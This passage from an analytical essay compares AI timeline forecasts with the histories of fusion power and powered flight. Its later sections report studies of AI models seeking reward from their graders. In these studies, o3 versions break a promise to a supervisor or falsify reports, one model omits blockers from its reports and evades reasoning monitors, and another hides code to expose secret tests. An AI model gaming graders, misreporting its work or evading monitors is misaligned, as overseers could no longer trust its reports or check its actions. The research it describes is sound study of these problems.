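Heninger argues the opposite in his review, that there are many paths to fusion and only one has to succeed. He gave separate odds for seven projects that might get there by 2035. If they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be above 98 percent, so his 80 percent estimate already allows heavily for projects failing together.

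The argument that more attempts make success more likely is a good one for plasma gain, because tokamaks, other magnetic designs and lasers can fail for different reasons. It is much weaker for power plants, because nearly all the leading designs burn tritium and have to survive the neutrons this produces. If tritium breeding and wall materials each have an independent 80 percent chance of being ready, the chance that any design needing both will succeed is at most 64 percent, however many companies try.

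### What SPARC's results would show

Comparing SPARC's confinement with the standard formula is a better test of the field-and-size rule than checking whether SPARC passes breakeven. ARC's target of 400 megawatts assumes 90 percent of the confinement the formula predicts, according to *ARC Physics Basis Overview*. If SPARC matches that figure and its gain approaches 10, physicists will have predicted the performance of a machine with twice JET's field times radius before anyone built it. The threshold would then have been real, but higher than people thought in the 1970s.

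At 70 or 80 percent, SPARC would probably still pass breakeven, but ARC would need more current or a larger size. ARC has already grown from a radius of 3.2 metres and 200 megawatts of electricity (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2020) to a 2026 version that is nearly 50 percent wider, with twice the output. If the gain stays below 1 after several campaigns, the rule would be in doubt, and the most likely reason would be a new kind of plasma behaviour like those that surprised the builders of the large tokamaks.

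People who think the forecasts left out most of the requirements can accept that SPARC will reach a gain above 1, so that result would not count against their view. Trying to run SPARC at full power without wrecking its wall can test their view on exhaust and disruptions. SPARC has no blanket and will burn too briefly to provide much evidence about neutron damage.

At a gain of 50, alpha particles would supply about 90 percent of ARC's heating, compared with about 70 percent in SPARC at its best. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) raises the question of what SPARC should establish before Commonwealth settles ARC's design. The company wants to deliver power in the early 2030s, so it cannot wait long for the answers.

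The gap between SPARC's first breakeven shot and ARC's first year of regular electricity sales will be the stronger evidence on the missing requirements. If it is about five years, most of the remaining engineering could be done in parallel with enough money and staff. If SPARC reaches a gain of 10 and there is still no working plant in the 2040s, gain was the wrong measure to base forecasts on.

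## The case that AI will follow flight

In January 2021, Kokotajlo used the history of flight to attack a common argument that human-level AI is far off because the brain is too complex, efficient and mysterious for engineers to match. He replied that birds were mysterious too, yet people built aeroplanes soon after their engines became strong and light enough. By his estimate, the largest neural network at the time was about a thousandth of the size of a human brain.

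### Shorty, Longs and the graph of engines

Kokotajlo presents the dispute as two parallel conversations, one about AI and one about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty, the optimist in both, argues that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people should be able to build winged machines that do the same once their engines match bird muscle. Shorty makes the same argument about AI, treating the brain as a giant neural network and replacing engine power with size and training time.

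Longs doubts that anyone knows what the key variables are. Birds flap their wings, while the planned flying machines have fixed wings and propellers. Birds can also soar for miles without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody in the 1800s can explain how. Evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Longs makes a similar case about AI, arguing that brains learn from far less data than neural networks do, and probably by a different method.

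Kokotajlo had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect the power and weight of historical engines to see who had been right about flight. The resulting graph shows the power-to-weight ratio rising through the nineteenth century and reaching that of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew. Kokotajlo concluded that Shorty was "entirely correct" about flight. Kokotajlo had guessed the key variable before he saw the data, although he already knew when the Wrights flew.

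The data are limited. Nanjajjar could not find figures for many early engines, most of the data points for steam use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the line for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo thinks the overall pattern would hold even if bird muscle were twice or half as strong.

### The steps of the argument

He first argues that more of the key variable makes the design problem easier. If the Wrights had never lived, somebody would still have flown eventually, because an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight can lift a crude and inefficient machine. Extra power increases the number of designs that work, so inventors need less insight to find one, though it doesn't make every design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground with any engine. He thinks compute helps AI researchers in the same way, and that they can also use it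 to search for better designs automatically.

Next he argues that the brain's complexity is no evidence that AI is difficult. Even if human-level AI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long, he writes, "my brain would still look the way it does". A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth and movement harder. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more time to kill an animal, so animals evolved instincts instead. Refinements to the brain can evolve easily, since natural selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations. And much of the brain's structure may exist to make people want to survive and reproduce, desires that a capable machine does not need.

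The brain is about equally likely to be complicated whether AI is easy or hard. If that likelihood is 99 percent in both cases, someone who starts with even odds on whether AI is easy still has even odds after learning that the brain is complicated.

This step is sound, but it removes only one reason for pessimism. Another, unrelated to complexity, is that powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence appeared in only one lineage. That suggests intelligence is harder to reach, at least for evolution. Kokotajlo also admits in a footnote that the essay does not argue that size and training time are the key variables for AI.

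From these steps he derives a test for objections of the form "the brain has property X, and nobody knows how to build it". An objection counts only if X is probably necessary and engineers will probably be slow to find it once they have enough of the key variable. Similar objections about birds' flapping, soaring and energy efficiency fail the test because aeroplanes need none of them.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* makes the kind of argument the test is meant to assess. It estimates that the design of the human brain reflects hundreds of millions of decisions optimised by evolution, and argues that a child learns by far more sophisticated processes than an AI does, from a tiny fraction of the data. The number of decisions has no bearing on either half of the test. The point about data might be relevant, and Kokotajlo works through it himself.

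Kokotajlo thinks it is a weak objection that a person who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes work well. In his stronger version of the objection, the AI that would transform the world has to run companies, design chips or lead armies, where there is little data and mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from few examples, and projections suggest that larger networks will still need more data than people do. Data efficiency might therefore be both necessary and slow to arrive. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but is not convinced, partly because he made up some of its premises to show what a good argument would look like. He suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued as plausibly about energy efficiency or control in flight,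 and been wrong both times.

The test is hard to rely on because people have to apply it in advance. In 1895 nobody could have shown that working out how to control an aircraft would take only a few years. People judge whether something will be slow to find using the same intuitions about progress that the test was supposed to constrain. The test is still useful because sceptics have to name a particular requirement and explain why it is hard, as fusion's critics can with tritium breeding.

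### Maxim, Langley and the Wrights

Was Shorty really "entirely correct"? The first people with strong engines did not fly, and the people who flew did not have strong engines.

Hiram Maxim, inventor of the Maxim machine gun, built an enormous steam-powered flying machine in Kent. It ran along a track, with guard rails to stop it rising more than a little. On July 31, 1894 it pushed upward so hard that it broke a guard rail, and Maxim shut off the steam. He had shown that a machine could lift itself and its crew, but he had no proven way to balance or steer it in free flight, and he soon gave up.

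Samuel Langley, who headed the Smithsonian, had more reason for confidence. In 1896 one of his unmanned steam-driven models flew about a kilometre, and the US War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a pilot. His assistant Charles Manly developed an outstanding petrol engine for it. On October 7 and December 8, 1903, a catapult on a houseboat launched the machine over the Potomac with Manly aboard, and both times it fell into the water. Langley blamed the launching gear. Many later engineers blamed the frame, which was too weak for a machine of that size. Manly also had no good way to keep the wings level.

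Nine days after the second crash, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds and covered 260 metres. The figures below are rounded, and the total weights include the people aboard.

| | Maxim, 1894 | Langley, 1903 | Wrights, 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine power (horsepower) | 360 | 52 | 12 |
| Engine weight (kilograms) | 280, without the boiler | 94, with cooling water | 82 |
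| Engine power per kilogram of engine (watts) | 960, without the boiler | 410 | 110 |
| Total weight (kilograms) | 3,600 | 340 | 340 |
| Engine power per kilogram of total weight (watts) | 75 | 115 | 26 |
| Result | Lifted briefly off its track | Crashed twice at launch | Flew |

Maxim's boiler and water weighed much more than his engines, and counting them would bring his engines down to a few hundred watts per kilogram, still well above the Wrights'. Biologists' figures for bird flight muscles run from around 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight to a few hundred in a burst. That puts the Wrights' engine at the bottom of the range, as Kokotajlo found, and Langley's at the top or beyond it.

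A short calculation explains how the weakest engine could win. In level flight the wings' lift equals the machine's weight *W*. If the wings and body produce *R* times as much lift as drag, the drag is *W*/*R*. The propellers have to overcome that drag at speed *v*, and they turn only a fraction *e* of the engine's power into useful work. The engine must therefore supply

P = W × v / (R × e)

The Wrights' machine weighed about 3,300 newtons and flew at about 13.5 metres per second. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 7 and propellers that were 75 percent efficient, both reasonable estimates, the formula gives 8.6 kilowatts, or 11.5 horsepower. Their engine produced about 12 horsepower. If their propellers had been only 50 percent efficient, they would have needed 17 horsepower and could not have taken off.

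The Wright brothers achieved this efficiency through their own experiments. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published formulas predicted, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. They then treated a propeller as a wing moving in a circle and used the same measurements to design it.

Langley's engine could have flown a machine of the same weight and speed with about a fifth of the Wrights' combined efficiency, R × e. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that more power makes the design problem easier, because with four times the power an inventor could get by with bad wings and propellers. The extra power could also have lifted a heavier, stronger frame. But neither Langley nor Maxim could use surplus power to balance a machine in flight.

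Kokotajlo's illustration also failed on stability. To show that a hugely powerful engine would make flight easy, he imagined a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. Readers told him that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise a craft hanging from its rotors, and he withdrew the example. He later wrote that the mistake made him take somewhat more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

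### Whether control decided the decade

Kokotajlo has a good reply to this. He grants that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but argues that they did not determine the decade. Inventors needed a way to control the aircraft, but they found one quickly.

The dates mostly support him. In 1899 Wilbur Wright used a kite to test a way of balancing an aircraft by twisting its wings. By the autumn of 1902 the brothers had made hundreds of flights in a glider they could control in all three directions. The two bicycle makers had solved the problem of control in about three years with their own money, and only then looked for an engine. They wanted one that produced about eight horsepower and weighed no more than about 90 kilograms. No manufacturer would supply it, so their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built one in six weeks. A petrol engine with that power and weight would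 have been very hard to get fifteen years earlier.

The flights in France are even better evidence, because they show what strong engines could do with poor control. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906 on a 50-horsepower engine, and Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in January 1908. French pilots were still turning clumsily when Wilbur Wright showed them how to bank that August. They had read about the Wrights' gliders and tried to copy them since 1903, so their work was not wholly independent. But their machines were quite different, and somebody would very probably have flown by 1910 without the Wrights.

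Maxim's engines are an awkward case for this argument. If they were good enough in 1894, the remaining work took nine years, more than the "few years" Shorty promised. Defenders can answer that a steam plant that boils away its water could never have powered a practical aeroplane, so the count should start with light petrol engines around 1900. That is reasonable, but it relies on hindsight to choose the right engine.

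The Wrights also worked out control on gliders, before they had an engine, so better engines did not make control any easier for them. Maxim and Langley concentrated on power and lift, but somebody who worked on balance could solve control. The aeroplane came soon after adequate engines partly because the Wrights had already done so.

Flight is also possible with a power source much weaker for its weight than bird muscle. In 1977 the *Gossamer Condor*, a very light aircraft pedalled by a cyclist, flew a figure-of-eight course on about a third of a horsepower. That is roughly a tenth of the Wrights' power per kilogram of total weight, which fits Kokotajlo's estimate that the muscles of fit people deliver about a tenth as much power for their weight as a bird's. The power needed for flight depends on how much the designer knows, and in 1903 it happened to be near what bird muscle delivers for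 its weight.

Flight therefore fits the threshold forecast to within about a decade. That accuracy would have been impressive in 1880, but it is less useful in an argument about AI where one side expects the decisive step in 2027 and the other around 2040.

### What Kokotajlo did not claim

Shorty is a character, and Kokotajlo did not adopt his forecast outright. He called the precedent of birds and planes "weak evidence" that human-level AI will arrive at about the compute of a human lifetime. He wanted somebody to study other cases in which engineers tried to copy nature, to see whether flight was typical. When a reader suggested that fusion might teach the opposite lesson, he agreed that it might. He also left open how to count the compute in a human lifetime.

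He firmly concluded only that sceptics must do more than point to the brain's complexity. They must show that a particular missing property is both necessary and slow to find. The history of flight supports this well, since most of what puzzled people about birds never mattered to aeroplanes.

### What the optimists say now

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he has since joined, still respect forecasts based on the brain. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits the method with a "surprisingly good track record". Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, has since 2001 put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50 percent. Hans Moravec did less well on dates, predicting 2010 and then 2040.

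Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the most detailed forecast of this kind, with a median around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, examines why that now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra was roughly right about how fast spending and chips would improve. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. She expected it to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent.

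Together with somewhat faster growth in computing itself, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference of more than 200-fold over five years. Using the measured rates in a similar model moves the forecast to about 2030. The Astral Codex Ten review also found that no new paradigm had been needed since 2020. This supports Shorty's view, although a forecast that is right only after a correction six years later is weaker evidence than one that was right at the time.

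The AI Futures Project now relies more on measurements of AI systems than on comparisons with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains one method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The target is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the target corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach the target in May 2028.

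This is still a threshold forecast, but it is harder to fault than the engine forecast because it tracks something close to the capability itself, much like forecasting flight from the length of test glides. Its inputs are uncertain, however. Kokotajlo gave 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the present speed-up, and starting from that value moves the forecast date to spring 2030.

He has kept the two-part test and applies it to his own forecasts. In December 2025 he wrote that only two limitations of current AI seemed especially plausible to him: it can't learn continuously on the job, and it learns poorly from little data. He doubted that either ability was necessary for automating AI research. He thought companies could make up for slow learning by pooling the experience of all their deployed AI agents, and for the lack of continuous learning by keeping large files of notes and updating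 the models often. He expected the automated researchers to find better methods soon afterwards. The forecast is weakest in its claim that AI can automate research despite these limitations, because the rest of the forecast depends on that claim.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, then all forecast that AI would probably be able to replace every human researcher at an AI company in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

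They acknowledged that even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November. Part of the new forecast comes from rerunning that model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. This method is fragile because so few simulations match. Their simpler extrapolations, which leave out any further speed-up from automation, mostly point to between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

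Other people have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also devotes a section to the many sceptics. Recent forecasting errors favour the optimists. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. However, 18 months is a short test, and fusion's triple product rose on trend for 27 years before it stalled.

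Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thought AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and said that limitations such as data inefficiency "will melt away relatively quickly" once that happened. Erdil gave AI around a 20 percent chance of becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent.

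They disagree mainly about whether AI systems working with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data can keep improving themselves for long. If the systems can, they might find even a necessary and difficult missing property within months. Erdil does not think the evidence for this feedback loop is strong enough, and his median date for full automation is 2040. But he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

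## The case that AI will follow fusion

Few people who expect AI to fall short of forecasts deny that models have improved. They argue that the forecasts leave out problems that more compute will not solve, much as forecasts for fusion plants left out the need to breed tritium and build walls that can survive neutrons.

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its claim on how well each technology is understood and funded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the board. According to the post, physicists fully understand the laws behind fusion, scientists agree that an existing blueprint will work, and a worldwide consortium is spending tens of billions of dollars on it. For AGI, the post says, nobody agrees on the rules that decide whether it will work, most experts think existing designs will fail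 at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions.

The point about money is out of date, because AI companies now spend more in a year than ITER will cost in total. The claim about scale is also out of date, since larger training runs and better methods have greatly improved models without a new basic design. The point about laws still stands. In 1955 Lawson could calculate how hot, dense and well insulated a plasma must be, and AI researchers have no comparable equation for how much compute a given ability takes. But fusion's forecasters had the equation and still got their dates wrong, so the lack of one is weak evidence about AI forecasts.

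One reader replied that experts keep finding fusion harder than they expected and AI easier. The post's author answered that people have predicted thinking machines since Charles Babbage's time in the nineteenth century and have always been too optimistic. Moravec's forecast of 2010 did prove too early, but Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks too late.

Another reply to *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, from a reader, is harder to answer. Fusion itself has been easy since the first hydrogen bombs, about seventy years ago, and only controlled fusion is hard. A plasma cools down if it escapes control, but the reader argued that a general AI would not need such careful control to keep running, so it "is more like a nuclear bomb than like a nuclear reactor".

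A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that predicting AI from the amount of compute available is a bit like predicting fusion power from the date when factories can make the magnets. The commenter expected AI to need paradigm changes, and so to arrive later than compute forecasts indicate. Fusion's recent history partly supports the analogy. Factories learned to make the magnets around 2018, which brought breakeven in a tokamak much closer, but a power plant still needs a tritium blanket and a durable wall.

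### Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", have developed the sceptical view furthest. They compare AI to electricity rather than fusion, and expect it to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But like sceptics of fusion plants, they treat laboratory performance as one requirement among several and expect the others to take decades.

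Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that models will stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them turned to the normal-technology view. The pair wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone persuaded by the disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. Narayanan gave a newer version of the argument in a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, which the newsletter published as *What will be left for us to work on?*

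*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that large language models have made no progress on six missing abilities: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. That claim is out of date, at least for planning, since models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

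*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives a clearer example of a hidden requirement. AI systems learn to see from video much less well than they learn from text. The post argues that researchers already have enough compute and video, so they must be missing a method. It also claims that models are far below human level with text, which is no longer true of programming or mathematics.

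### Learning on the job

A language model does most of its learning before its release. After that, it can read notes and instructions, but its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed until the company trains a new version.

Narayanan contrasts this with a person who is stuck on a problem, sleeps on it and comes back with a better way of thinking about it. He argues that people improve their concepts while they work and that today's AI systems cannot. He found that most research on continual learning tries to stop a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones, and that little of it tries to improve the network's concepts. He calls this account a set of hypotheses and wants them tested.

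More compute might not help, because a larger training run still produces a model that stops learning once it is released. Safely updating a model while it is in use requires a method that buying more chips does not automatically provide.

An experiment designed for another purpose gives some idea of how clumsy present methods are. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They wanted to teach finished models invented facts, such as that OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotation marks in code. For each invented preference they generated about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens (word fragments), and trained the model on them.

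In early trials the models could state the new fact when asked but often failed to use it when they wrote code. A new employee would learn the same rule from one line in a style guide. Recall stayed low on some tasks even after the team changed the training recipe. The retraining also left some models unable to end an answer, so they ran on into garbled text.

Models can also follow such a line if it is in their instructions. The researchers did not put it there because a model might disbelieve it or treat it as a test. So Kokotajlo's proposal that companies keep large files of notes looks workable for simple rules. The experiment is evidence against his proposal only for jobs that require knowledge that will not fit into notes, and nobody has measured how many such jobs there are.

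### Reliability over long work

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps. Narayanan points out that a 70 percent benchmark score could describe two very different agents. One always succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and always fails on the other three, so a company can give it the seven. The other has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, so nobody can safely leave it to do one unsupervised. None of the agent benchmarks he examined distinguished between the two.

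His team collected ten to twelve measures of reliability and sorted them into four groups:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result each time
- robustness to small changes in its surroundings
- calibration, or whether it can tell afterwards that it failed
- operational safety, which separates a recoverable mistake from deleting a company's database

In the paper's tests on two benchmarks, models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months improved steeply in accuracy, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard highlights the paper's recommendation that developers measure accuracy and reliability separately. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working unsupervised, and doing high-stakes work.

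Fusion has a similar gap between what a machine can do and what it does reliably. The National Ignition Facility is known for its best shots, but a laser fusion power plant would need nearly every shot to work, many times a second.

Extra compute does improve reliability somewhat. If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and someone can check its answers, five independent attempts will include at least one success 99.8 percent of the time. If nobody can check and the user takes the majority answer, that answer will be right only about 84 percent of the time. Repeated attempts don't help when an action can't be undone.

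The other way to increase reliability is to make fewer mistakes per hour. A model with a time horizon of 24 hours completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. If it is equally likely to go wrong in every hour, it would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about three and a half hours, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. To reach 99 percent on 24-hour tasks, its time horizon would have to grow 69-fold, or a little over six doublings. On this assumption, reliability follows the same trend as capability, but with a delay. Narayanan's measurements suggest that reliability has been improving more slowly than that, though they cover only two benchmarks and none of the models released since July.

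Driverless cars are AI's closest match to fusion's record so far. Several car companies promised them for about 2020, and Cruise, one of the leading developers, has since closed. But Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. In the same month, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Reliability came years late, and unusual situations still cause trouble.

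### Judgement that nobody can check

Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as with a program that has to pass tests, but badly where people disagree about what a good answer is or learn only years later whether an answer was good.

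Narayanan therefore expects AI to keep improving at tasks with checkable answers and to lag at the rest. More compute allows more attempts, but a model learns little from them if the scoring is unreliable. His main example is creativity, which he calls "the epitome of an unverifiable task". In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to producing the great insights that connect unrelated fields, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

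That example is already somewhat less convincing. In November 2026, AI was used in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. His distinction still holds, because mathematicians and computers can check a proof. But finding something checkable can evidently take a great deal of invention, which models have learned to provide.

The harder cases are deciding which problem deserves a year of work, or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. Narayanan's team is trying to test this kind of judgement. They give an agent a few thousand dollars and a machine learning research problem that human researchers have solved, but whose solution is not yet published. The agent cannot look up the answer, and those researchers can judge its work. Narayanan had no detailed results to present in July.

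Narayanan and Kokotajlo disagree less about this than they may seem to. Narayanan accepts that AI might soon greatly improve the speed and efficiency of AI systems, since both are easy to measure. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AI automating AI research, much of which consists of training a model and measuring the result. They disagree about whether systems that got better in measurable ways would then acquire judgement too.

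### Models that learn to please their grader

Lost confinement alarmed fusion researchers because adding heat to a plasma that was too cool also made its insulation worse. Similarly, the training that makes an AI model more capable may also make it less trustworthy.

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that seeks a high score from its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write in the style the grader prefers, the model is tracking the grader, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

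They first tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target in most cases. The method did worst on the model trained to please the user, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

Then they applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested whether the models' code would follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European Union law. The choices were harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the code followed the grader more as training went on, whichever of the three the grader conflicted with. When the grader was not involved, the results changed comparatively little. The rise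 was pronounced on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then finish its coding task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing at all costs and leaders who insist on honesty, and the other set swapped their preferences. The early version of o3 broke its promise 40 percent of the time after the first set and 24 percent after the second. The late version broke it 87 percent of the time after the first set and 9 percent after the second.

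The first set of documents did not teach the late version to cheat, since it had broken its promise about as often before this retraining. The second set, which said that the grader wanted honesty, made it keep its word far more often, and an outsider who saw only that behaviour would have taken it for an honest model. The results were similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

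The researchers also examined models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. The table compares the gap between opposite sets of documents in each experiment. A larger gap means the model followed the grader more.

| Model | What the training added | Behaviour measured | Gap before (percentage points) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | More reinforcement learning | Breaking a promise | 16 | 78 |
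| gpt-oss-120b | Cheating on tests | Coding style | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Cheating on tests | Coding style | 2 | 15 |

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the work on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the o3 result may reflect something particular to OpenAI's methods. However, Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from Anthropic, which found that its model Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders as training went on, without writing the reasoning down. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward.

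### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, gives a reason to expect the problem to grow. An AI model can earn points in a training environment with a trick that works only there, or by working out what the grader rewards. The second method is useful in nearly every environment, so practising it in one should help in the others.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose practice at a local trick helps in every other environment by 1 percent as much, and practice at reading the grader helps by 10 percent as much. With one environment, the two habits get equal benefit from training. Now spread the same amount of training over 101 environments. Each gets 1/101 of the practice, plus whatever carries over from the other hundred:

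local trick: (1 + 100 × 0.01) / 101 = 2 percent of the original benefit

reading the grader: (1 + 100 × 0.10) / 101 = 11 percent

Both habits develop more slowly in any one environment, but reading the grader now has more than five times the advantage. In the essay's simulations, reading the grader could win even if it was very rare at first, as long as training was varied enough.

The result depends on assumptions that the essay calls unrealistic. For instance, it sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that skill at the task doesn't help a model that is reasoning about its grader. A reader objected that reasoning about the grader may be useless without skill at the task, in which case training would not favor developing both.

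Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research have since developed a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They introduced it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) and tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Companies vary the training because they want general models. If the prediction is right, the usual way of making a model more general also makes it more likely to seek reward.

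### Does the trouble stop the capability?

Losing confinement threatened the ability to produce fusion, because a plasma that leaks its heat barely burns. Reward-seeking does not threaten a model's ability to program in this way. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish the job. Reward-seeking is more like the bursts of heat at the plasma's edge, which came with better confinement and threaten the wall around the plasma.

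OpenAI's newest models fit the same description. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. According to the models' system card (the safety report released with them), as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

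An agent that doesn't mention a missing file is no less skilled, but someone now has to check its work. This matters most to a company that wants to remove the person who checks.

When models recognise that they are being tested, the measurements that forecasts rely on become less reliable. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up signs that the model was aware of grading in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, although in those episodes the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it.

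In work that nobody can check well, reward-seeking could stop AI from becoming more capable. A model that aims for a high score learns to produce what looks right to its grader, and further training raises the score without raising the quality. If Narayanan is right that judgement is the missing requirement, this would be one reason more training fails to supply it. In work that can be checked, reward-seeking mostly affects how far people can trust the results. It matters little there to forecasts of when AI will be powerful, but it does matter to forecasts of when companies can leave AI unsupervised.

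### Moving definitions

Fusion promoters have sometimes loosened a goal as its date approached, as Helion did with net electricity. A loose definition lets a forecaster claim success even if what listeners expected hasn't happened.

AI's central term, AGI, was loosely defined from the start. Narayanan calls it "famously slippery" and finds two main families of definitions. One requires AI to resemble people across a range of mental abilities, and the other requires it to perform a range of economically valuable tasks. He prefers to separate four achievements: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any other. He compares them to the Hawaiian islands, which explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as their ship gets close. Fusion forecasters needed to separate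 scientific gain, wall-plug gain and a working plant in the same way.

Self-improvement is the easiest of the four to redefine. A company could announce it after a language model had proposed many small changes to its own design and a program had tested them and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan calls that glorified tuning, and researchers have had simpler versions of it for years. Readers could easily take the announcement to mean self-improvement in its strongest sense, in which AI replaces the inventiveness of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI.

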